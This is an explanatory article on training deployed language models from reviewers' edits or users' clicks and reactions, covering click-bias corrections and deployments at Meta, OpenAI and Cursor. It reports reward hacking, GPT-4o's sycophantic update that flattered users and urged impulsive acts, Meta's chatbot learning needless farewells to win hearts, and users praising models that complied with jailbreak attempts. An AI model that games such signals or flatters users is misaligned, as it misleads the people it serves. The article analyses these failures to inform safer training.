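# Training AI on Reviewers' Corrections or on Raw Production Clicks

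## How a deployed model learns from the people who use and check it

A language model in everyday use does not improve unless its maker trains it further, which requires examples of good and bad answers. Companies that use a model collect such examples as a side effect. Employees check what the model writes and correct some of it, and users rate answers, accept suggestions or send annoyed replies. Both kinds of record can be used to train the next version, and companies in customer support, medical documentation and programming tools have trained on one or the other.

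A firm in this position has two logs. One records its reviewers' decisions, which are either approvals (letting an output through unchanged) or overrides (editing, replacing or rejecting it). The other records production signals, the traces that users leave in normal use, such as clicks, thumbs-ups, accepted suggestions and irritated follow-ups. The second log is usually much larger because it grows with traffic and takes up nobody's working hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a single autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day, which is more than any review department reads. The firm must therefore decide which log to train on and how much of it to check first.

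### A thousand drafts

Suppose a mail-order company has a model that writes 1,000 draft replies to customers. A clerk reads each draft and approves, edits or replaces it, and the customer who gets the reply may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. 900 of the drafts are right and 100 are wrong. Of the wrong drafts, 60 have obvious errors, such as discussing a product the customer never bought. The other 40 have errors that are hard to spot, such as an outdated refund deadline in an otherwise correct letter.

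The company does not know these numbers, because it sees only what clerks and customers did. The clerks' catch rate is the share of the 100 wrong drafts that they override. The company cannot calculate it from the log alone, because a wrong draft that a clerk approved looks exactly like a right one. A wrong override, where a clerk overrides a right draft, looks like any other correction. To estimate the catch rate or the rate of wrong overrides, the company would need a gold set, which is a set of test cases that people label carefully without having seen the model's answer.

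In one of the 60 easy cases, a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The draft apologises, promises a refund and asks the customer to post the kettle back. The clerk deletes that request because every clerk knows the company does not want cheap damaged goods back. The clerk also adds that the €10 voucher a colleague promised on the phone yesterday is on its way. The model had no record of the phone call.

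This one case leaves up to six records:

- the draft, with the customer's message and any documents the software passed to the model
- the final text that the clerk sent
- the time the clerk spent on it, here two and a half minutes
- the clerk's stated reason, "no return needed for damaged goods"
- the customer's click, if there is one
- the customer's next message, here a question about when the voucher will arrive

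Commercial tools can log most of this. Google Cloud's *Send feedback to Agent Assist*, part of the manual for a tool that suggests answers to support staff, lists fields for whether a suggestion appeared on the employee's screen, whether the employee clicked or copied it, and how correct the employee judged it to be. For summaries, the tool also takes the start and submit times and the submitted text, and uses them to calculate how long the employee spent and how often employees edit. *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) describes a similar log at the software company Salesforce, where one draft may have several pieces of feedback or none. Salesforce also stores any altered version of the model's text, because an application may translate or split the text before the employee sees it, and the employee then rates something the model did not write.

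Customers leave little feedback on the replies they receive. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, while their next messages showed detectable praise or annoyance on about 8%. At those rates, the mail-order company's 1,000 replies would bring in about six ratings and 80 follow-up messages showing praise or annoyance. Developers at work differ from people buying kettles, so these are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, but they explain why it takes a large volume of replies to build a large log of clicks.

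A user's follow-up message can show what was wrong with a response as well as whether the user liked it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) separates praise from four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something that was missing.

### Three routes from record to model

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. The company pairs the customer's message about the kettle with the clerk's final letter, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that letter a more likely response to the message. Approved drafts can serve as targets in the same way. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues note in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of training on human feedback, that this method discards answers without positive feedback,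 although they may hold useful information. In the kettle case, the model would train on a letter without a return request, and nothing would mark the return request as the mistake.

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same request, one marked as better, so the mistake stays in the training data. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. An edit supplies such a pair without extra labeling, with the draft as the worse answer and the final text as the better one. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, favor this over imitating the final text because users may repair a poor draft only partway. A half-repaired letter is a bad example to imitate, but the pair is still correct because the letter is better than the draft it came from.

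In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements or reactions. The mail-order company could train one on its log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or on how heavily clerks edited each draft, and use it to score thousands of new replies that no clerk or customer will read. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model at Meta that predicts whether a user will respond to the company's assistant with a "Love" reaction. This method is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score in ways that do not serve the purpose the score stands for.

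Some firms use the human reaction itself as the score, without a reward model. Cursor does this with accepted and rejected code suggestions. This method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained, so logs from earlier versions can't be used. Cursor has to send each new version to its users and wait for their reactions, a cycle that Jackson and colleagues estimate takes one and a half to two hours. A company with 1,000 letters could not gather reactions nearly that fast.

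All three routes can use the same edit. Misra and colleagues use the final text as a target, the draft and final text as a pair, and the amount of editing as a penalty for the model to reduce. They prove that each route has strengths that depend on the users, the data and the model. In their tests with simulated users, a combination did better than any single route. None of the routes separates the different changes within an edit, so if the company trains on the kettle letter as it stands, it trains the model on the voucher as well as the correction.

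### Corrections with another purpose

Much of the feedback behind today's models came from annotators paid to write example answers or pick the better of two. A clerk, by contrast, corrects a draft in order to finish the case. Misra and colleagues see this as an advantage of edits. Users have a stake in the result, so their edits can be assumed to be of reasonable quality, whereas paid labels typically need a quality check. This is a good reason to think the letter was fit to send, but a weaker reason to think the clerk's changes show what the model should have written. A clerk with a long queue may leave a clumsy sentence alone because it does no harm, and will add a missing detail about the voucher because it is true.

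Reviewers often add information that the model had no source for, at least in medicine. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters in which software drafted the clinical note and a clinician edited it. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support. These edits may be correct, because the clinician may have seen a lab result or spoken to the patient off the recording. But a model trained on the edited notes is being trained to state facts it has no source for.

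*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach Airbnb tried that falls between paid annotation and collecting labels as a by-product of ordinary use. Forty human support agents annotated more than 5,000 live customer cases for training as they handled them. For each case, they saw two draft replies, marked which was better and by how much, recorded whether they would use it and why, rated the documents behind it, and named any missing knowledge.

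This arrangement lets a reviewer compare the label with what the employee then did. The two sometimes conflicted. An agent might mark draft A as better and send draft B, or reject a draft for its formatting and use the same formatting in the reply. Still, the preference labels matched the agents' actual replies more often than under Airbnb's older procedure of offline annotation in spreadsheets (a score of 0.83 against 0.64). The time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks.

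### Which log, and how much checking

The source of a record and the checking it gets before training are separate choices, so overrides aren't necessarily more carefully checked than clicks. A curated feedback set consists of examples that someone has selected, checked and labelled before training, while raw data is used as it was collected.

Developers have trained models on both reviewers' corrections and production data, with and without checking them first. Jeong and colleagues trained models on edited medical summaries, both with and without the unsupported edits. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) splits support employees' replies into single factual claims and checks each against the records available to the model. Cursor's autocomplete trains on acceptances and rejections as they arrive. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026),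 from Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, starts from logged customer conversations and trains only on failures that an independent review has confirmed.

| | Raw | Curated |
|---|---|---|
| **Overrides** | Every letter goes in as the clerk sent it, voucher included. *Example:* the unfiltered runs of Jeong and colleagues | The deleted return request stays in as a lesson and the voucher comes out. *Examples:* the filtered runs of Jeong and colleagues; Stoianov and colleagues |
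| **Production signals** | Every click or follow-up counts as it came. *Example:* Cursor's autocomplete, in Jackson and colleagues | Reviewers establish what went wrong in a logged conversation before anyone trains on it. *Example:* Jiang and colleagues |

There is direct evidence that the column matters for overrides. Jeong and colleagues could not publish real clinicians' edits, so they simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, drawing the content from summaries that clinicians had written. Three small open models trained on the raw edits came closer to the clinicians' versions but also made more unsupported statements. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, and in 80% of cases they found the summary from the model trained on raw edits less well supported than the original model's. A model trained without the unsupported edits did at least as well as the original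 in 90% of cases. Ten patients is a small sample, but the automatic measures on the larger test sets mostly show the same pattern.

Checking has drawbacks, and Stoianov and colleagues measured some of them. They could verify 74.8% of 8,680 claims in the employees' replies, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. In one comparison, they rewarded a model either for covering everything the employee had claimed or for covering only the verified claims. Rewarding only verified claims cut the share of answers flagged for hallucination from 39.1% to 32.5%, but it also cut the share that addressed the customer's need from 72.6% to 68.3%. The team still used the unverified claims to find gaps in the model's knowledge base and tools.

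The case for checking is less settled for production signals. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports better instruction-following from training on raw conversations, with no reward model or preference labels. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) instead makes updates selective, because a user's message may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of complaints helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. At Keeta, the share of bad cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of training on confirmed failures. The ablations compare ways of learning from verified repairs, so they cannot show how much of that drop came from verification.

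A firm can also leave the data raw and check the finished model instead. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this approach for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. Cursor turns user reactions into reward signals and can release a new version as often as every five hours, but each version must first pass tests for significant regressions. These tests can block a bad version, but they don't remove a misleading signal from the data, so it will skew the next version too unless engineers find it and change the reward.

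## What a click records and what it leaves out

Customers can click only on what they have noticed, so a missing click may mean that a customer disliked an answer or never looked at it. Training on raw clicks treats the two cases alike. Search engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained chatbots on user reactions, and they developed a correction that partly fixes it.

### Position and clicks

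Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of students who used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. To test whether this was only because Google puts the best result first, the team secretly swapped the top two results for some participants. In searches where independent judges preferred the result in second place, these participants clicked only the first result 10 times and only the second 7 times. The swapped group had only five people, but the unaltered searches show the same bias towards the top result. The researchers attributed it to trust in the search engine. They also found that people who saw the results in reverse order clicked on less relevant ones, so a click partly depends on which other results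 are shown.

Clicks did better when read as comparisons between results. If a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, the third probably looked better to them. Such comparisons matched the judges' preferences about 81% of the time, while two judges agreed 89.5% of the time. But a skipped result always stands above the clicked one, so these comparisons can only contradict the existing order. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, note that a model trained on them tends to reverse the ranking.

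Their alternative keeps the clicks and weights them. It starts from a simple examination model, similar to one that Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno used for advertisements in 2007:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(liked, given examined)

The first factor is the chance that a user looks at a result, which in the simplest version depends only on the result's position. The second is the chance that a user who looks at the result likes it enough to click.

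Suppose the mail-order company's help page lists several suggested answers to a question. Answer A stands at the top and answer B further down.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Customers who examine it | 80% | 20% |
| Of those, customers who like it | 30% | 50% |
| Raw clicks | 240 | 100 |
| Clicks divided by examination rate | 300 | 500 |

A gets many more raw clicks than B. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the chance that the customer examined the answer, so a click on A counts 1.25 times and a click on B counts five times. The corrected counts estimate how many clicks each answer would get if all 1,000 customers examined it, and B's count is higher. The method needs no explicit dislikes because it counts only clicked answers. In training, the same weights set how much each clicked example counts.

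### Finding the examination rates

The company can't get the 80% and 20% from its click log, because each click rate combines both factors. Joachims and his co-authors separate them with an experiment. The site sometimes swaps the top answer with one further down and compares how often customers click on the same answer in each place. Customers like A equally well in either place, so if its click rate falls from 24% at the top to 6% in B's place, customers examine the lower place a quarter as often. That ratio is enough to rank the answers, because multiplying all the rates by a constant doesn't change their order.

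Varying the list means that some customers will see a worse one than the company could have shown them, but without variation a system can keep repeating the same mistakes. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, describe the extreme case, a filter that displays only what it predicts users will like. Users never see the items it rejects, so their reactions can reveal only its mistakes about the items it shows.

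Joachims and colleagues tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. They ran the swaps for seven days, trained a ranking model on 21 days of clicks, and then mixed its results with a rival ranking's in one list to compare how often users clicked each. The new model beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. It beat the same kind of model trained on raw clicks on 95 queries and lost on 60, with 102 ties. In their simulations, more data steadily improved the corrected model but hardly helped the uncorrected one, because more clicks repeat the position bias instead of averaging it out.

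The estimated rates have to be roughly right. If the company believes that 40% of customers examine B, the corrected count is 250 and A wrongly stays ahead, although by less than before. If it believes 10%, the count is 1,000. The simulations suggest that guessing too high is safer, since it still tends to beat no correction. The large weights also magnify chance, so ten extra clicks on B add 50 to its corrected count. Engineers can limit this by setting a minimum examination rate, which brings back a little of the bias. Random misclicks matter less, because with enough data they don't change which ranking comes out best. Deliberate fake clicks aren't random, so they might change it.

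A much larger test was less encouraging. The Chinese search company Baidu released logs of 1.2 billion search sessions, along with expert relevance labels for almost 400,000 pairs of queries and documents. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) found a clear position bias in these logs and tried several standard corrections, including inverse propensity weighting. The corrections reliably improved predictions of what users would click, but not the ranking as measured by the experts' labels. The choice of training objective and input features made a larger difference. These results are compatible with those of the live test, which picked the winner by clicks, because clicks may not agree with expert judgement.

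This is the method's main limit for a company that wants right answers. Suppose answer B promises a refund period that the company abolished last year. Customers like the answer because the old period was longer, and the correction raises its count from 100 to 500. Although the correction is calculated properly, the company will promote a wrong answer more strongly than it would have with raw clicks.

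Position can also influence people after they have looked. The students in the eye-tracking study had seen the top two results and still favoured the first, which the simple examination model doesn't account for. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel suggest letting the second factor depend on position too, which makes the model more complicated.

### Who reacts, and who stays silent

A chatbot usually shows one answer at a time, so position matters less. The larger gap is that many users read an answer without reacting to it. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the WildFeedback project, which found feedback in 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations (just under 4%). Much of that feedback was as brief as "wrong".

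Other counts are far higher. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled 34 conversations, each with at least two user messages, from WildChat, a collection of chats by people who shared their logs in return for free access to GPT models. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user messages and in 85 of the 86 from the fifth onwards, counting a rephrased request as feedback. On the team's hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of those it flagged were correct. A company's estimate of how often its users react thus depends heavily on what it counts as feedback and how it detects it.

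Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to giving feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface with prompts and aids to address these barriers. Twenty people tried both it and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more and better feedback with the aids. At least some of the missing feedback is therefore due to the interface, and a company can get more by improving it.

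A low response rate is misleading when the people who respond differ from those who don't. Nasraoui and Shafto argue that they usually do differ, because people weigh the effort of responding against what they expect to gain, and an angry customer may expect to gain more than a contented one. Suppose 900 of the mail-order company's customers are satisfied with their replies and 100 are not. If 1% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the log will contain nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. Ten times as much traffic would give 90 and 100, which is just as misleading. Dividing each count by its response rate would recover the true numbers, but a swap experiment can't measure those rates, because the company would need to know what its silent customers thought.

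The bias can also favour the model. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 user requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each of two chat collections. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average. The team read examples and found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. In one collection, LMSYS, many praised exchanges were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules. Training towards such praise would reward the model for complying with these requests.

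Conversely, a customer who learns that the deadline for a return has passed may well give a correct reply a thumbs-down because the news is unwelcome. Liu and colleagues looked for one version of this, complaints about refusals, and found little. Fewer than 3% of the model's answers were refusals, and they were about as common before praise as before complaints. But these data don't measure how often users complain about bad news in a correct answer, which is different from a refusal.

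A user's thanks can also mislead. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models work on tasks for simulated users by day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. In one set-up, the judge was a separate model that read the user's request and reaction but never saw the result. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether their request had gone through. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Reading the reactions more accurately would not have helped, because they couldn't contain information that the customers didn't have.

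In Kongsilp's shopping test, where users could see what the model had bought, the wording of reactions mattered more. One version of the judge mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of its five training runs collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work. The users were simulated and the models very small, so the exact rates won't carry over to a real help desk, but the underlying problem will, because a customer who thanks the clerk for a promised refund doesn't yet know whether anyone booked it.

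### Correcting for silence in a reward model

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, extend the search engineers' idea to reward models for language models. Their standard example is a user who copies an answer:

copy = liked × acts

Both factors are either 0 or 1, and a copy appears only if the user likes the answer and is someone who acts on it. If no copy appears, the user may have liked the answer but not bothered to copy it, disliked it but been willing to copy a good one, or disliked it and been someone who would never copy anything. The chance of acting also varies with the request. People copy a useful fact into a document, but they seldom copy a line from a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it.

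The method trains two estimators together, one for the chance that a user likes an answer and one for the chance that a user acts. It uses both to estimate how likely it is that a silent user liked the answer. If an answer has an estimated 60% chance of being liked, and satisfied users copy this sort of answer 90% of the time, the chance of silence is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46, and the chance that a user likes it and stays silent is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The probability that a silent user liked the answer is therefore 0.06 / 0.46, or 13%. If satisfied users copy this sort of answer only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.54 / 0.94, or 57%, just below the original 60%. Training then counts the first silence as mostly a dislike and the second as almost no evidence either way. It repeats the calculation as the two estimators improve.

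Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets with explicit ratings, hiding most of the information to imitate a log of copies. They measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained. On UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers, a model that treated every silence as a dislike explained 15%, the best of the earlier corrections 48%, and the new method 52%. On HelpSteer the figures were 12%, 28% and 31%, and on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF they were 55%, 75% and 79%. Most of the gain therefore comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, a change that earlier methods had already made in part. The new method's advantage over the model that treated silence as dislike was largest when few satisfied users acted.

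Training with the better-scoring reward model also made a language model's answers safer. The team used the reward models to fine-tune Qwen2.5, a language model with seven billion parameters, and a second model graded the safety of its answers. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.84 with the naive reward model to 0.93 with the corrected one. On another set, WildGuardMix, it rose from 0.77 to 0.88.

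The experiments used no clicks from real users. The proof that the method is "unbiased", as the title calls it, holds if the estimated probabilities behind each silence are correct. But a copy rate alone gives only the product of two factors, the share of users who like an answer and the share of those who act. A 12% copy rate could mean that 60% of users like the answer and a fifth of those copy it, or that 20% like it and three fifths of those copy it. Search engines can tell such cases apart by swapping results, but the method of Wang and colleagues has no comparable experiment. The proof also assumes that, for a given answer, users are as likely to act whether they liked it or not, which the example of the angry customer contradicts. The method also treats every copy as a sign that the user liked the answer, so it doesn't filter out popular wrong answers either.

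### Do complaints make a model better?

Written complaints can show what went wrong, but Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used that content to train models. They took conversations with complaints from WildChat and from LMSYS, whose chats come mostly from people comparing models on a public website. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two variants of new answers, one based only on the user's original request and the other also based on the first answer and the complaint. The team fine-tuned two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per variant.

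They scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. GPT-4 graded both. The scores after training on WildChat conversations were as follows (the two benchmarks use different scales):

| Model and benchmark | Before training | New answers written without the complaint | New answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
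| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model, so the last two columns matter most. On the long questions, both models did worse with the complaint than without it. With LMSYS conversations, including the complaint slightly improved Vicuna's MT-Bench score, left Mistral's unchanged, and lowered both models' scores on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already spell out what they want in WildBench requests, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

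Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that complaints are a poor signal. In their first design, they took strong answers to 500 hard questions and had a model plant an error in each answer in four different ways, producing 2,000 flawed answers. The same model wrote a complaint explaining how to fix each error. In the second design, they used 1,000 real complaints from shared chat logs. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the flawed answers with and without the complaint, and a stronger model checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

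The team also asked the stronger model to compare the two revisions directly, without showing it the complaint. The last column below covers the cases where only the revision made with the complaint solved the problem, so a reliable judge should have chosen that revision every time.

| Reviser and type of error | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge prefers the real fix |
|---|---|---|---|
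| Gemini 3 Flash, planted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaint | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaint | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Complaints clearly helped the models repair their answers. Even a bare statement that the answer was wrong produced about a third of the gain from a full explanation, so logs of thumbs-down ratings may be somewhat useful. The LLM judge often failed to pick the repaired answer, either choosing the flawed revision or calling a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge favoring changes in style. They also found that a model judges less accurately when it can't fix the error on its own. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right revision in 72% of such cases, compared with 88% when it could.

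In the earlier study, Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the rewritten answers directly. Answers written with the complaint beat those written without it only 48% of the time when the reward model saw the complaint, and 19% when it didn't. Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer a strong reply to this part of the study by showing that a judge can produce such figures even when the complaint has led to more repairs.

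Their evidence is firmer for planted errors than for real complaints. Human annotators agreed well with the automatic check on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only weakly on real complaints (0.24). The 34% and 54% in the table depend on the weaker check. This check measures whether a revision dealt with the complaint, so it favours a reviser that has read the complaint, and it counts mistaken complaints as much as justified ones. Nobody compared the pairs of revisions by hand at scale, because annotators found the long answers too hard to tell apart.

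The reply also does little to weaken the training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no model, although they expect their findings to hold in training. The losses on WildBench came from trained models answering new questions, and the same GPT-4 judge had recorded gains for those models on MT-Bench. A judge that just overlooked the benefits of complaints would not produce gains on one benchmark and losses on the other. It might overlook more of those benefits on harder questions, so measurement error could explain part of the loss, but probably not all of Mistral's fall from 51.7 to 31.8.

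The two teams also used different complaints. Before testing real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove those that reflected only one user's wishes, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints. A human annotator checked 165 of its decisions and agreed with 86%. Liu and colleagues applied no such filter, so their models may have learned many personal wishes as if they were general rules. Training on the filtered complaints, with graders who know the original errors, would test that explanation, but neither team has done this.

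## Training directly on production signals: four deployments

The experiments on complaints used small models and recorded chats. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have trained products on their own users' reactions, and each has published an account of what went wrong.

### The case for learning from users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* argues that paid annotators are a poor substitute for users because annotators follow a company's guidelines, and users' goals and values are more varied than those guidelines assume. Training on users' reactions lets a model learn from the people the product is for, instead of learning to satisfy annotators.

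Cursor wants to use live sessions to train its coding agent, Composer, with real programmers instead of simulated ones. Composer gets most of its training in simulated sessions, where it works on a copy of a codebase and receives a score for the result. Jackson and colleagues write that engineers can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly faithfully, but that the programmer who gives instructions and judges the outcome is much harder to imitate. A second model could play the programmer, but its errors about how people behave would then affect Composer's training.

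Live data is also recent, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for Meta's social chatbots. The researchers trained two copies of one model, one on requests users sent to the latest version and the other on requests sent to older versions. In an A/B test, which gives each user one of two versions at random, the copy trained on recent requests did 10.6% better on one measure of engagement and 1.6% better on another. The copies differed only in their training requests, so the result supports using recent conversations, whether or not a company also trains on users' reactions.

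### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Meta chose this signal because it was clearly positive, common enough at Meta's scale, and associated with users coming back. In a regression that controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%. These are correlations, so people who liked the chatbot anyway may have given more hearts and stayed longer.

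The team trained a reward model on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation and a label for whether the last message got a heart. Because hearts are rare, the team raised their share of the examples to 10%. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example. Wang and colleagues found that counting missing feedback as negative does much worse than methods that correct for the missing feedback.

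The reward model nevertheless predicted hearts well. Its scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that those versions had produced in A/B tests. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward to offset the lower scores.

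Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The training used a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety for all three, and only the weight on predicted hearts varied. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million user requests.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
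| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's gain in hearts is far larger than chance would explain. The moderate version's gain has a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to almost 19%. The intervals for both versions are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every request as independent although one person may send many.

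Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful. In the standard formula for such reward models, the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The moderate version's average score is 0.07 below the baseline's, so annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time. The aggressive version's average is 0.25 below, which raises that share to about 56%. The average loss is therefore modest, although losses may be larger in some kinds of conversation.

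Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also began to end conversations too early. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version replied with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

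The farewells resulted from a pattern in the training data. Users tend to give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Users were responding to the earlier conversation, but the heart was recorded on the goodbye. Training then made goodbyes more common, including in conversations that had not gone well.

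The other rewards did little to prevent this, partly because each reward model scored answers to its own set of requests, so the helpfulness model did not grade the answers that the heart model was shaping. Meta's team suggests rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, which should rule out most needless goodbyes, but left this for future work. The team considered the moderate version a healthy balance. That version didn't repeat its farewells as the aggressive one did, but it still used "bye" nearly three times as often as before.

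### Thumbs and flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and why the company's checks did not stop it.

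OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose a customer asks the mail-order company whether it was unfair to refuse a late return. An honest reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from a reward that predicts thumbs-up. A flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.8.

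| Weights | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward 0.7, thumbs 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Main reward 0.5, thumbs 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, training favours the flattering reply. The main reward still ranks the two replies correctly, but it no longer has enough weight to decide the result.

The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably only part of the cause. The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model used memory, and OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the flattery. OpenAI reported no test that removed only the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from it.

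Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy. It decided to release the model based on the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

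The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it partly measured the same signal used in training. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training teaches a model to earn more thumbs-up, the model will do better on a test that counts them, whether its answers have improved or become more flattering. Meta's team proposes using predicted hearts to block bad releases. This has the same weakness, so the team also recommends separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

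OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain known limitations in its update announcements. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a new model before its general release. OpenAI still described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, and it did not promise to stop training on them.

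### Engagement and the limits of a reward model

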